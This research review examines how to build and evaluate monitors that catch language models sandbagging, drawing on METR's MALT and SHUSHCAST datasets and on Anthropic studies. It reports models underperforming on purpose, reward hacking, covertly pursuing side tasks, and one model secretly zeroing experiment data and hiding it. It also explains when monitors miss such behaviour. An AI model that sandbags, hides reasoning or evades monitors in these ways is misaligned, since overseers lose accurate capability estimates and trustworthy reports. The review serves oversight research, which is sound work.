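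Such a procedure can reduce false labels, but like the second model that Haroen and colleagues used to confirm labels, it misses sandbagging that leaves no sign in the transcript. Evidence left by the act itself helps in such cases. In a case that Anthropic describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. The zeros show what happened even if the trace does not. However, this was sabotage of research rather than underperformance on a capability test.

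*Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* argues that naturally occurring examples are closer than constructed ones to dangerous future sandbagging because they are more natural, but further from it because they are less serious. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the paper recommends that researchers test their methods on both kinds.

### METR's MALT dataset

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset that combines instructed and natural examples. METR had begun using monitors in its own evaluations but had no labelled runs to check them against. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents, built on 21 models, working on software and research problems. The transcripts cover 403 tasks from 86 families.

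| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Prompted runs with sandbagging-like behaviour | 1,505 |
| Unprompted reward hacking | 103 |
| Unprompted giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Unprompted reasoning about features of the task | 15 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as awareness of being tested | 34 |
| Benign runs that a person reviewed | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign runs without individual review | 8,229 |

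The numbers add up to slightly more than 10,919 because one run can have several labels. METR made 7,179 of the transcripts public and withheld those for unpublished tasks, partly to keep the tasks out of future training data.

In nearly 90% of the reviewed runs with a labelled behaviour, the behaviour was prompted. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found no severe unprompted example. The 32 cases of giving up come closest, but a model can give up for innocent reasons. METR's methods were also better suited to finding reward hacking than to finding sandbagging. They relied partly on anomalous scores, and a cheating agent may get an impossibly high score, while a sandbagging agent may get a low one that looks like any other failure.

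#### Editing the traces

For the prompted runs, METR told the model to underperform in various ways and to avoid being caught in its code or output. The model often wrote in its traces that the user had told it to sabotage the task. A monitor could have caught these runs by noticing mentions of this instruction, which a real sandbagger would not have received.

METR therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit the traces. In one example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "Since I want to sabotage this task", and the rest stayed the same. METR put all the traces through this procedure, including those from unprompted runs. Otherwise, the editor's wording would have appeared only in the prompted runs, and a monitor might have reacted to the wording instead of the sandbagging. METR checked about a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits. If those runs were a random sample,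 the true error rate is probably below 3%.

The editing removes one artificial clue but leaves another, because the model now declares that it wants to sabotage the task without giving a reason. A real sandbagger would presumably have one, such as avoiding retraining. METR acknowledges that the prompted examples are often obvious. METR had asked the model to hide the behaviour in its output, so much of the evidence is in the trace, and monitors did worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the traces.

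#### One model's sandbagging

All the prompted sandbagging runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose it because Anthropic provided its unedited reasoning and because it followed the instructions far more consistently than the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR also tried. This choice made the dataset feasible, but it means that a catch rate on MALT measures only how well a monitor detects sandbagging by Claude 3.7 Sonnet under METR's prompts.

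The sandbagged runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the benign runs come from many models. A monitor trained on this data might therefore learn to recognise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style and only appear to recognise sandbagging. Comparing the sandbagged runs only with benign runs by the same model on the same tasks would remove this shortcut.

#### How reliable the labels are

METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 runs: every run with a labelled behaviour and the 1,014 confirmed benign ones. METR estimates that 6% of the labels on the 8,229 unreviewed runs are wrong, or roughly 490 labels. If a researcher used the unreviewed runs to measure false alarms, even a perfect monitor might seem to have a false-positive rate of up to 6%. METR used only reviewed runs for its published monitor results.

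The number of MALT runs with each label cannot be used to estimate how often models sandbag. About 14% of the dataset consists of prompted sandbagging-like runs only because METR chose to produce that many. The unprompted counts also depend on METR's choices about which runs to review, and on which tasks could have anomalous scores.

### Too open, too strange or too silent

A model instructed to sandbag may state its plan more often than one that sandbags for its own reasons, which would make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sandbagged runs that state the plan and 30% of those that don't. If 90% of instructed runs state the plan, the monitor catches about 89% of them. If only 40% of uninstructed sandbagging runs stated it, the same monitor would catch 56%. Reporting the two catch rates separately could make results easier to apply elsewhere. METR similarly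 warns that its results may overestimate monitors' accuracy, because models could learn to hide their intentions better than they did under its simple prompts.

A weak motive can make sandbagging either easier or harder to catch. Without a convincing reason to fail, a model may make absurd mistakes that any monitor would notice, or it may choose answers by position and leave no sign of this in its trace. In a few of Haroen and colleagues' runs, Kimi sandbagged despite doubting the note, so those traces don't show how a model reasons when it believes its future is at stake. Instructed models may be too easy to catch, whereas models that researchers train directly may be too hard, because they can fail silently where a real sandbagger would have to plan. Taylor and colleagues expect that models that reason about their strategy could be easier to detect than theirs, or harder if they adapt to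 attempts to expose them.

No source is therefore a neutral standard. If a monitor catches instructed, motivated and trained sandbagging at similar rates, the result is less likely to depend on one artificial feature of the examples. If the rates differ widely, their average has no clear meaning, because nobody knows what mix of these cases real sandbagging would resemble.

### Attempts and successes

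Researchers must also decide whether to label all attempts at sandbagging or only successes. Li and Siegel counted only successes. METR labels attempts because, for many of the behaviours in MALT, it isn't clear what success would be or how to measure it, and because failed attempts are worth recording, as they may appear before models can sandbag competently. However, reviewers then have to interpret what the model was trying to do, which can be ambiguous.

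Failed attempts to sandbag are common in some settings. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes stated in the trace that they intended to sandbag on a programming task, then produced correct code. It suggests that having to write working code makes it harder for models to underperform when they intend to.

Runs in which the model tries to sandbag but fails fit neither the sandbagged nor the benign group. The model didn't underperform, so its score is accurate, but it wasn't trying its best, and a monitor that flags the run has detected a real attempt to sandbag. Suppose a model tries to sandbag in 100 runs and succeeds in 60. The monitor flags 45 of the successes and 38 of the 40 failed attempts, in which the model states its plan openly in the trace. The monitor also flags 10 of 200 benign runs.

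| Treatment of the 40 failed attempts | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as sandbagged | 83% | 5% |
| Count them as benign | 75% | 20% |
| Leave them out of both groups | 75% | 5% |

The monitor behaves the same way in every row. Leaving out the failed sandbagging attempts gives the clearest measure of how well it protects the test score, and researchers can report separately that it flagged 95% of them. The 95% figure matters to anyone looking for a tendency to sandbag, because an unprompted attempt would be a warning even if the model still passed the test.

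Other exclusions can remove real sandbagging. In a study of sandbagging on machine-learning tasks, Anthropic discarded runs in which the model failed to finish. This keeps simple breakdowns out of the data, but it would also remove runs in which the model sandbagged by stopping early, one of the behaviours METR labels in MALT.

For its main results, METR compared sandbagging runs only with benign ones, leaving out runs labelled with other misbehaviour, such as reward hacking. It separately tested a harder version in which the monitor also has to tell sandbagging from other misbehaviour. The easier comparison suits an evaluator who will investigate any flagged run, whatever is wrong with it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a low score hides a capability needs the harder one, because a run flagged for cheating may have a score that is too high.

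## What the monitor reads: the trace, the final answer, or both

After labelling their runs, researchers have to decide how much of each run the monitor will see. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 6. Its trace correctly reaches 282, but it answers 272. A monitor that reads only the answer sees a wrong number and can't tell why, while one that reads only the trace sees correct working. A monitor that reads both can see that the model had the right result and gave a different one. If the trace had also contained the sentence "I should get this one wrong", the trace alone would have been enough to reveal the sandbagging.

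| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | A wrong or surprisingly poor result | Flagging honest mistakes; passing failures that look like those of a weaker model |
| Trace only | A stated intention to fail | Flagging a plan that the model didn't carry out; passing a run whose trace never mentions the plan |
| Both | A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer | Excusing the mismatch as a slip; accepting a persuasive justification for a bad answer |

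In an agent run, the "answer" includes everything the agent does outside its trace, such as its commands, code and messages. A monitor without access to the trace therefore still has much more evidence than it would on a multiple-choice question, where it would get only a letter.

Li and Siegel's monitor read entire responses but still attributed some mismatches between reasoning and answer to genuine mistakes. This is often reasonable, because models sometimes reason correctly and then write down the wrong option. A pattern across many questions is better evidence of sandbagging than one mismatch. If a model's answers contradicted its reasoning on 1% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of hazardous ones, honest mistakes would be an unlikely explanation, but a monitor that judges one response at a time can't make that comparison. METR similarly suggests that detecting genuine sandbagging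 may require comparing a model's performance across tasks.

Reading only the trace leads to a different error, because models don't always follow the plan in their trace. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave models a reason to fail and looked at the MMLU questions they normally got right. On 78% of these, GPT-4o-mini's trace showed signs of intent to sandbag, but its final answer was correct. In one case the model named option B in its trace but submitted A, the right answer. A monitor that saw only these traces would flag many runs in which the score was accurate.

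### What an answer key adds

Evaluators usually have an answer key and could show it to the monitor. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing so on monitors that look for ordinary reasoning errors, not sandbagging. Eight monitors read 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. When told the correct answer, they flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Knowing the answer didn't detectably help them catch the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They flagged about 8 points fewer of those (95% confidence interval: 20 points fewer to 3 points more).

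The monitors with the answer key had an average balanced accuracy of 80%, where balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions that the monitor passes. A rule that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the key would have reached 89% without using any of the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and changed the answer key. When the key listed flawed solutions' own wrong answers as correct, seven monitors flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When they paired sound solutions with a false key, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor cited a faulty reasoning step, although the reasoning was sound.

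An answer key would make it easier for a sandbagging monitor to flag responses for being wrong rather than for showing signs of intent. Bloom and colleagues suspected their monitor of flagging wrong answers in this way. The monitor's explanation might not reveal the problem, because it could cite suspicious reasoning even when the monitor reacted only to the wrong answer. Evaluators can check for this by running the monitor with and without the key and comparing how often it flags honest wrong answers.

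The answer key may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically unsound. With such a key, a monitor could flag a correct answer as sandbagging.

### Traces that reassure the monitor

Showing a monitor the trace as well as the final answer can make it less accurate. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models whose training conflicted with principles later given in a prompt. The models increasingly broke the principles and wrote plausible justifications in their traces. A small monitor, Llama 3 8B, correctly flagged some answers as violations when it saw only the answers, but approved the same answers when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error in at most 2 of 60 cases.

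A trace could make a sandbagged answer look reasonable in the same way, although Howe and Carroll were not studying sandbagging. They point out that such a trace could even be an accurate record of the model's reasoning, if that reasoning was biased towards a conclusion. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, also warn that long, elaborate traces can deceive monitors.

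Evaluators could use Howe and Carroll's method on sandbagging by scoring each response twice, once with the trace and once without, and counting how often adding the trace turns a correct flag into a pass. They could also flag a response if either score was suspicious. This would recover some of the missed cases but produce more false positives. If each score has a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

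### Hiding the trace in MALT

METR tested how much the trace helps by giving monitors MALT transcripts with and without the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made monitors worse at catching sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. According to METR, an agent that cheats usually does so in its code, which the monitor can still read, while some of the behaviour METR labelled as sandbagging appears only in the trace. The size of the effect on sandbagging is less clear, because METR calls access to the trace "key" in its summary but describes the loss as a "slight dip" in its discussion.

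Part of the effect also comes from what METR counted as sandbagging. Of the 1,505 prompted runs, 268 have a label for reasoning about the task, which includes reasoning about whether the task is a test. In one of METR's examples, the agent concludes that it is not being evaluated and decides to do the work properly. Its code shows no sign of sandbagging because it is an honest attempt. METR also told the monitor to look for this kind of reasoning. If hiding the traces made a monitor miss all 268 runs and changed nothing else, its catch rate would fall by up to 18 percentage points, even though it detected actual underperformance just as well.

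The reward-hacking result is uncertain because, as METR cautions, few of those runs have visible reasoning (only about 45, by its run counts). If hiding the traces turned five catches into misses, the catch rate would fall by 11 percentage points, but the drop would not be significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test. A result of "little difference" could therefore include a loss that an evaluator would care about.

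The two sets of runs also differ in model and prompt. The sandbagging runs came from one model, which METR had told to keep the behaviour out of its code and output. The reward-hacking runs came from several models that had received no such instruction. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the prompts rather than the type of misbehaviour. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need reward-hacking runs with the same instruction, but METR found that prompting models to reward hack did not work very well.

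### SHUSHCAST: side tasks as a stand-in

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype test of whether monitors detect an agent doing something it shouldn't. The agent receives a main task and a hidden side task, and must complete the side task without alerting the monitor. The monitor sees the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instructions, and estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than the main task.

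The six main tasks ranged from looking up an election figure on Wikipedia to a long machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks were mostly shorter and included counting the odd numbers in a list, copying a line of text to a file and installing a software package with a known security flaw. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

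METR treated GPT-5 with visible reasoning and GPT-5 with hidden reasoning as separate agents and set a threshold for each. Separate thresholds matter because a monitor might give all runs higher scores, including innocent ones, when it can read the reasoning. With a single threshold, the catch rate could rise just because the monitor flagged more runs of every kind.

Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught 52% on average when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could, a rise of 28 percentage points. METR's summary still gives the rise as "over 50 percentage points", which fits the earlier figures of 30% and 88% that METR corrected in July 2026.

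Even the 28 points may not be due to the trace alone. Because of data retention restrictions, METR could run the visible-reasoning version only on main tasks that were already public. At OpenAI's request, it also used only OpenAI models to monitor those runs. The two averages therefore cover different mixes of tasks and may cover different monitors. In MALT, by contrast, METR could remove the trace from a run and leave everything else unchanged.

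GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weakest monitors, couldn't process 23% of its runs because the transcripts were too long for it to read at once. Most of these failures involved agents with visible reasoning. METR excluded these runs from its average catch rates, but elsewhere in its results it gave them a score of zero, which counts as a pass. Under the second rule, adding the trace could lower a monitor's catch rate just by making the transcript too long.

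When monitors did read the whole transcript, they often described the unrelated activity accurately but treated it as acceptable. For example, GPT-4o identified that an agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but judged that this could be part of the main task.

#### How close a side task is to sandbagging

Side tasks are only a proxy for sandbagging. A side task requires extra actions, which usually leave evidence such as a new file or an installed program. A sandbagging agent does less than it could, so its transcript may look like that of an agent that found the task hard. METR asked the monitor to look only for the pursuit of other tasks and not to count a simple refusal to do the assigned task. Under those instructions, a monitor could be correct not to flag an agent that had deliberately stopped trying.

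METR accepts that a transcript may not reveal whether a model was sandbagging. It wants to test separately for "silent computation", work that a model does without making its reasoning obvious to an observer. Some of the current side tasks come close to this. When GPT-5 was the monitor, the side tasks it missed tended to be ones the agent could do mostly in its reasoning before writing a short answer. For these tasks, as for much sandbagging, the trace may be the only place a monitor could find clear evidence. SHUSHCAST therefore supports the general claim that seeing an agent's reasoning can help a monitor, but the 28-point rise is not an estimate of how much it would help against sandbagging.

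### Raw, summarised and rewritten traces

A monitor described as seeing a model's reasoning may be given either the raw trace, which is the text the model produced, or a summary of it. The difference could matter a great deal for catching sandbagging, because the evidence may be one sentence in several pages of ordinary work, and an accurate summary of the main steps could omit that sentence.

In SHUSHCAST, METR had GPT-5's raw traces through a collaboration with OpenAI but only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Visible reasoning made much less difference for Claude:

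| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Rise in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (raw traces) | 52% | 80% | 28 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summaries) | 72% | 78% | 6 | 21% |

METR suggests that the summaries may have left out useful evidence, or that the reasoning may have had less to add because monitors already caught Claude so often without it. The last column of the table adjusts for the second possibility by dividing the rise by the share of runs that monitors missed when the reasoning was hidden. Claude's reasoning still appears less helpful on this measure, so limited room for improvement may not fully explain the difference.

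The summaries may not have been the cause. The runs that monitors missed without Claude's reasoning may have been unusually difficult, and Claude may have written less about the side task in the first place. METR also warns that the results for the two agents can't be compared directly because they come from different mixes of runs. A proper test would give the same monitor the raw and summarised versions of the same traces.

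METR used a model to rewrite the traces in MALT in four ways: as a summary no more than half as long, in vague and terse language, in a mixture of languages, and with irrelevant musings added. Monitors did about as well on these versions as on the originals.

This suggests that an odd style doesn't by itself defeat a monitor. However, METR required the editor of the vague and padded versions to keep anything the agent had written about how it should perform, including any mention of sabotage. The summaries had to cover all the key information, and the mixed-language versions had to preserve the content. The experiment therefore tested whether monitors could recognise evidence in an unfamiliar form. As far as an outside evaluator knows, a developer's summariser isn't instructed to keep such evidence. A model that naturally writes short traces might also never mention its intention to sandbag.

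Outside evaluators have already relied on access to a model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the monitoring results were not misleading. An evaluator with only summaries of the reasoning would have to trust that the summariser hadn't removed evidence of sandbagging.

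### Whether the trace holds the evidence

Yang and colleagues distinguish whether the model writes down what is driving its decision from whether the monitor detects misbehaviour from what it reads. A catch rate combines the two. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A monitor may fail because the trace misrepresents the model's reasoning, or because the reasoning is too difficult for that monitor to judge. A better monitor could help with the second problem, but it can't read a plan that the trace omits.

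In March 2026, Chaudhary examined the first question for sandbagging. The study covered 2,419 sandbagged samples from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In each sample, the model had answered correctly under ordinary conditions but wrongly when the material it read gave it a reason to fail. Chaudhary used a list of keywords and a second model, GPT-4o, to check the traces for signs of sandbagging. Chaudhary then replaced each trace with the one the same model had written under ordinary conditions and checked whether the model answered correctly.

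In 2,402 of the samples (99.3%), the trace showed signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. Only the signs matter for a monitor. The published percentages imply that 14 of the other 17 samples also had such signs, but that the replacement didn't help. That leaves about three samples with no detected sign, so a monitor that relied on these signs could have caught almost every case in this study.

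This is an upper limit on what a monitor could catch from those signs, and an actual monitor might do much worse. Keyword matching, for example, missed 21% of GPT-4o-mini's sandbagged samples on school mathematics because the wording was indirect. The limit also comes without a false-positive rate. GPT-4o counted a trace as positive if it found either strategic behaviour or awareness of the evaluation, and an honest model that had read about the evaluation might also mention the evaluation in its trace. The share of traces that clearly stated an intention to fail may therefore be lower than 99%.

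The replacement test is limited because the substituted trace can contain the answer. In Chaudhary's arithmetic example, the ordinary trace works out the sum and names the correct option, so the model only has to repeat it. The test shows that the final answer depends on the text before it, but not that the sandbagging sentences in the original trace caused the wrong answer. A stricter test would remove those sentences and leave the model to finish the calculation itself.

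The limit applies only to these two models, with these tasks and prompts. The models that Taylor and colleagues trained left no signs of sandbagging in their traces, and their failures imitated those of an honest but weaker model. Showing a monitor the answer as well as the trace would therefore not have solved the problem.

Researchers can find out which limit they are facing by reading the traces of the runs their monitor missed. Suppose a monitor misses 40 of 200 sandbagged runs, and human reviewers find a stated plan to sandbag in 30 of the 40. A monitor that recognised every stated plan would raise the catch rate from 80% to 95%. Catching the other ten runs would require other evidence, such as an unexplained difference between the model's scores on similar tests.

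## Which model does the monitoring and what it is told

Evidence is mixed on whether a more capable monitor catches plans to sandbag that a weaker one overlooks in the trace. Li and Siegel found no clear difference when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the much larger GPT-5, but in two METR experiments the more capable monitors tended to catch more. The monitors in each comparison received the same instructions, so the results depend on the prompt as well as the model.

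### Does a stronger monitor catch more?

Li and Siegel repeated their test with GPT-5 as the monitor and the same prompt. They report that GPT-5 approved fewer sandbagged responses than GPT-4.1-mini, but by at most 9 percentage points, and that the differences were not statistically significant. In their chart, however, GPT-5's bars appear higher than GPT-4.1-mini's for several of the models, which would mean that GPT-5 missed more of their sandbagging. The text and chart are compatible if approval fell by up to 9 points for some models and rose for others. Either way, the replication is not good evidence that GPT-5 was the better monitor.

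The comparison is also weak evidence that GPT-5 was no better. Suppose one monitor approves 25 of 100 sandbagged responses and its replacement approves 16. The replacement misses over a third fewer, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two samples are independent. If both monitors read the same responses, a paired test, which uses only the responses on which they disagree, would be more sensitive. The comparison also needs false-positive rates.

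In MALT, METR compared recent OpenAI and Anthropic models as monitors. GPT-5 did best, even though METR ran it without extended reasoning. At a threshold where monitors flagged 5% of benign runs, the highest catch rate for sandbagging was 78%. The Claude monitors did poorly. METR suspects this was because it used the same prompt for every model and did not refine it.

Another possible explanation is that the Claude monitors were nearly always judging other Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the sandbagged runs, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. A Claude monitor might find the habits of its own model family less suspicious than a GPT monitor would. The MALT results are not enough to tell this explanation apart from METR's.

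The trend is clearer in SHUSHCAST, METR's test of whether monitors notice hidden side tasks. METR ranked the models by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model can complete about half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, while agents with longer horizons completed more of them unnoticed, though this may be partly because they completed more side tasks overall. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent would succeed unnoticed. A monitor that works well today may therefore do worse against a more capable agent.

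The overlong transcripts that METR counted as passes may explain some of the trend. Besides GPT-3.5 Turbo, the problem mainly affected DeepSeek R1, which could not process 8.7% of its runs. However, the trend also appeared among agents whose reasoning METR had hidden, and such failures were less common there. The trend is more reliable than a comparison between any two monitors, because the confidence intervals for some pairs of agent and monitor were about 50 percentage points wide.

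METR's examples suggest that stronger monitors are better at detecting what an agent is doing. GPT-4 Turbo missed an agent downloading and running a tool for finding security weaknesses, and GPT-4o missed a combinatorics problem in the middle of a long machine-learning task. GPT-5 caught nearly every agent that completed the longer and more obvious side tasks. But in one run it detected that the agent was keeping unnecessary notes, judged this harmless and gave a probability of 0.03, below its threshold of 0.12. METR thinks a person would probably have found the run suspicious.

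Capability may therefore help a monitor more with finding evidence in a long transcript than with interpreting it. That could explain why GPT-5 made so little difference for Li and Siegel, whose monitor read single answers to multiple-choice questions and so had much less text in which evidence could be missed. Researchers could test this by giving the same two monitors short and long transcripts containing equally clear evidence.

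### Anthropic's four Claude monitors

The most capable model available may not be the safest monitor, because it could share the hidden aims of the model it is checking. For this reason, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, an early experiment from 2025, focused particularly on whether weaker models could catch stronger ones.

The agents wrote and ran code to solve 16 machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to tell positive book reviews from negative ones. Anthropic collected 5 to 20 runs per task, from agents working normally and from agents it had told to underperform without being noticed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main sandbagging agent. The monitors were Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Each monitor read a transcript without the agent's task score, then gave a suspicion rating from 1 to 10.

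To measure detection, Anthropic compared normal runs with runs in which sandbagging had reduced performance. All four monitors had low recall (catch rates) at low false-positive rates such as 5%, and Anthropic concluded that they were not good enough to be an effective defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores for the different agents were further apart than Claude 3 Sonnet's, but it was only slightly better at telling the two kinds of run apart. This is possible because many individual scores can overlap even when the averages differ clearly. The two Haiku models did significantly worse.

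The stronger agent was harder to catch here too. When Anthropic told both agents to sabotage the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell about twice as far as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted less suspicion from the monitor, Claude 3 Sonnet.

The suspicion scores still had some value. When Anthropic used them to pick one transcript out of five, the pick was benign about 1.5 to 3 times as often as a random pick would have been. Scores like these might help discourage sandbagging during training, even if they are too unreliable to identify individual sandbagged runs.

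In the harder versions of the experiment, the agent could plan its sandbagging in private, and Anthropic removed this private reasoning before the monitor read the transcript. The monitor's prompt also warned that the agent's true reasoning was hidden and that the visible reasoning might not be genuine. The experiment therefore did not test trace monitoring, and its low recall is evidence about monitors that must rely on code and public explanations. A monitor with access to the private reasoning might have done much better.

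### Comparing models with one prompt

Models interpret instructions differently. One may treat a list of warning signs as a checklist and flag every match, while another treats the same list as a set of examples. When researchers give several monitors one prompt, they are comparing combinations of a model and a prompt, and another prompt might change the ranking. In this invented example, each figure is a catch rate at a false-positive rate of 5%:

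| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80% | 70% |
| Monitor B | 60% | 82% |

A study would put monitor A ahead by 20 percentage points if it used only prompt 1, and monitor B ahead by 12 if it used only prompt 2. If each monitor had the prompt that suited it best, they would be nearly level, at 80% and 82%. The Claude monitors in MALT may have had a prompt that suited them poorly, as prompt 1 does monitor B. The same could be true of GPT-5 in Li and Siegel's replication, since Li and Siegel had already used the prompt with GPT-4.1-mini.

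A shared prompt is still useful to an evaluator who plans to use that prompt and wants to know which model works best with it. To compare the models themselves, researchers could try the same ten prompts on each model, choose each model's best prompt on one set of runs, and compare the results on another set. They would also have to set a separate threshold for each monitor, as METR did in SHUSHCAST, because models may use the same scale differently.

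How much a monitor reasons before scoring also matters for the comparison. METR ran GPT-5 without extended reasoning in MALT, but with medium and high reasoning effort in SHUSHCAST. Two studies that used GPT-5 as the monitor may therefore have tested monitors of different strength.

### What goes into the prompt

An example problem in *Think Fast* (2026) contains a more recent monitor prompt. It names sandbagging, describes what different scores on a 100-point scale mean, and gives the monitor the agent's test score. The other prompts in this research make different choices:

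| Prompt | What the monitor must judge | Guidance | Additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Siegel | Whether the response was a genuine attempt | Warning signs; evidence on both sides | The question |
| METR (MALT) | Whether the agent underperformed on purpose or considered doing so | Eleven warning signs; three things not to count | The first five messages, repeated with each chunk |
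| Anthropic | Whether the agent manipulated the results to make them worse | What to expect from a genuine attempt; evidence on both sides | A warning that the true reasoning is hidden |
| *Think Fast* | Whether the agent was hiding its capabilities | Descriptions of five score levels | The agent's test score |

When METR asked monitors to look for sandbagging in MALT, they also tended to flag reward hacking, and when asked to look for reward hacking, they also tended to flag sandbagging. METR thinks a more specific prompt could reduce the problem.

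Anthropic found something similar in a second, preliminary experiment, in which a model wrote deliberately weak arguments for good solutions. Monitors gave each argument separate scores for sandbagging and exaggeration. The weaker monitors' exaggeration scores identified the sandbagged arguments better than their sandbagging scores did, but still not reliably. In both studies, the monitors may have been responding to general signs that something was wrong.

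The evaluator can also ask the monitor a much narrower question, such as whether the trace cites a particular motive, as in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. People can easily check the answer, but the evaluator has to know the model's motive in advance. With sandbagging that nobody planned, the evaluator would have to guess it.

A list of warning signs helps a monitor most when the test contains those signs. Four of the five behaviours that METR prompted for in MALT closely match items on the list in its monitor prompt, and they account for 1,282 of the 1,505 prompted runs (85%). The monitors' 78% catch rate might therefore not hold for a form of sandbagging that METR had not thought to list. A fairer test of the list would leave one behaviour out of the prompt and measure how often monitors still caught it.

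The instruction to gather evidence on both sides could keep a monitor from giving too much weight to one suspicious detail, but it could also lead the monitor to find innocent explanations for deliberate errors. Li and Siegel used this instruction, as did Anthropic, but neither study isolated its effect. Researchers could measure the effect by scoring the same transcripts with and without the instruction and comparing the catch rates at the same false-positive rate.

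Telling the monitor about the test has similar risks. A monitor that has the agent's score may flag poor results rather than signs of intent. When Yeadon and colleagues' monitors had an answer key, they flagged ordinary reasoning errors. If the prompt says that the model is probably hiding its knowledge of biology, the monitor may flag every wrong biology answer. Evaluators could check for this by naming the wrong subject in the prompt and seeing whether the monitor flags more honest mistakes in that subject.

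The agent's identity is one of the few details whose effect researchers have measured. METR told monitors which model had produced each MALT transcript and saw no difference in their performance. This may be because the sandbagging in MALT's prompted runs is often obvious, so the monitors had little need to estimate what the agent could do. The agent's identity might matter more if the only sign of sandbagging were an unexpectedly low score, since a mistake that is normal for a weak model may be suspicious in a strong one.

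#### Splitting long transcripts

METR split the MALT transcripts into chunks but didn't measure how much this improved the catch rate. One reason to split transcripts is that some in SHUSHCAST were too long for some monitors.

Splitting a transcript has drawbacks, though. If an agent finds the right result in one chunk and submits a different answer in another, the monitor may never see the contradiction. The evaluator must also combine the chunk scores. If a run counts as flagged when any of its chunks is flagged, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of benign chunks would flag about 10% of benign ten-chunk runs, assuming the errors are independent. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold using whole runs, with the same mix of lengths as in the real test.

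### Tuning and combining monitors

Researchers who try several prompts on a set of runs and report the best result from those same runs will overstate the catch rate, because some prompts do better than their long-run rate by luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each catch 75% of sandbagged runs in the long run, and researchers test them all on 100 sandbagged runs. If the prompts' results are independent, the best one will appear to catch about 83% on average. With only 17 sandbagged runs, the number in Bloom and colleagues' cybersecurity test, it would appear to catch about 93%. The overstatement is smaller when the prompts tend to catch and miss the same runs, as they probably would in practice.

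Tuning can also fit the prompt to quirks of the dataset. The reviewed MALT runs include no benign runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a prompt that revealed each agent's identity and told the monitor to distrust that model would do extremely well on them, but it would be useless for detecting sandbagging by any other model. Testing the prompt on new MALT runs from the same agents would not expose the problem, so the final test needs different agents as well as different transcripts.

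*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) optimised monitor prompts on synthetic transcripts of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, and then tested them on more realistic transcripts. Gains from the synthetic data carried over but soon levelled off, and further optimisation led to overfitting. The paper recommends the simpler method of having several advanced models and human experts write varied prompts, testing these on synthetic data and keeping the best. Extensive optimisation did not do meaningfully better than this method.

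The test covered scheming in general, so the benefit of tuning might be larger or smaller for sandbagging. METR expects better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable models to fix many of the monitor failures it saw in MALT, but it had not tuned the monitors used for its published results.

Evaluators can also combine several judgements. For example, *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* paired a list of 22 terms with a GPT-4o classifier. The research group Aether had one monitor select suspicious quotations and a second score them, which raised the average catch rate on coding side tasks by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

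Asking the same monitor repeatedly seems less promising. METR tried collecting several yes-or-no votes on each transcript and using the share of "yes" votes as the score. In initial tests, this cost much more than asking for a single score from 0 to 10 and did not work meaningfully better. Repeated votes can average out random variation in a monitor's judgement, but they don't help if the monitor overlooks the same evidence every time.

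## Thresholds, false alarms and rare sandbagging

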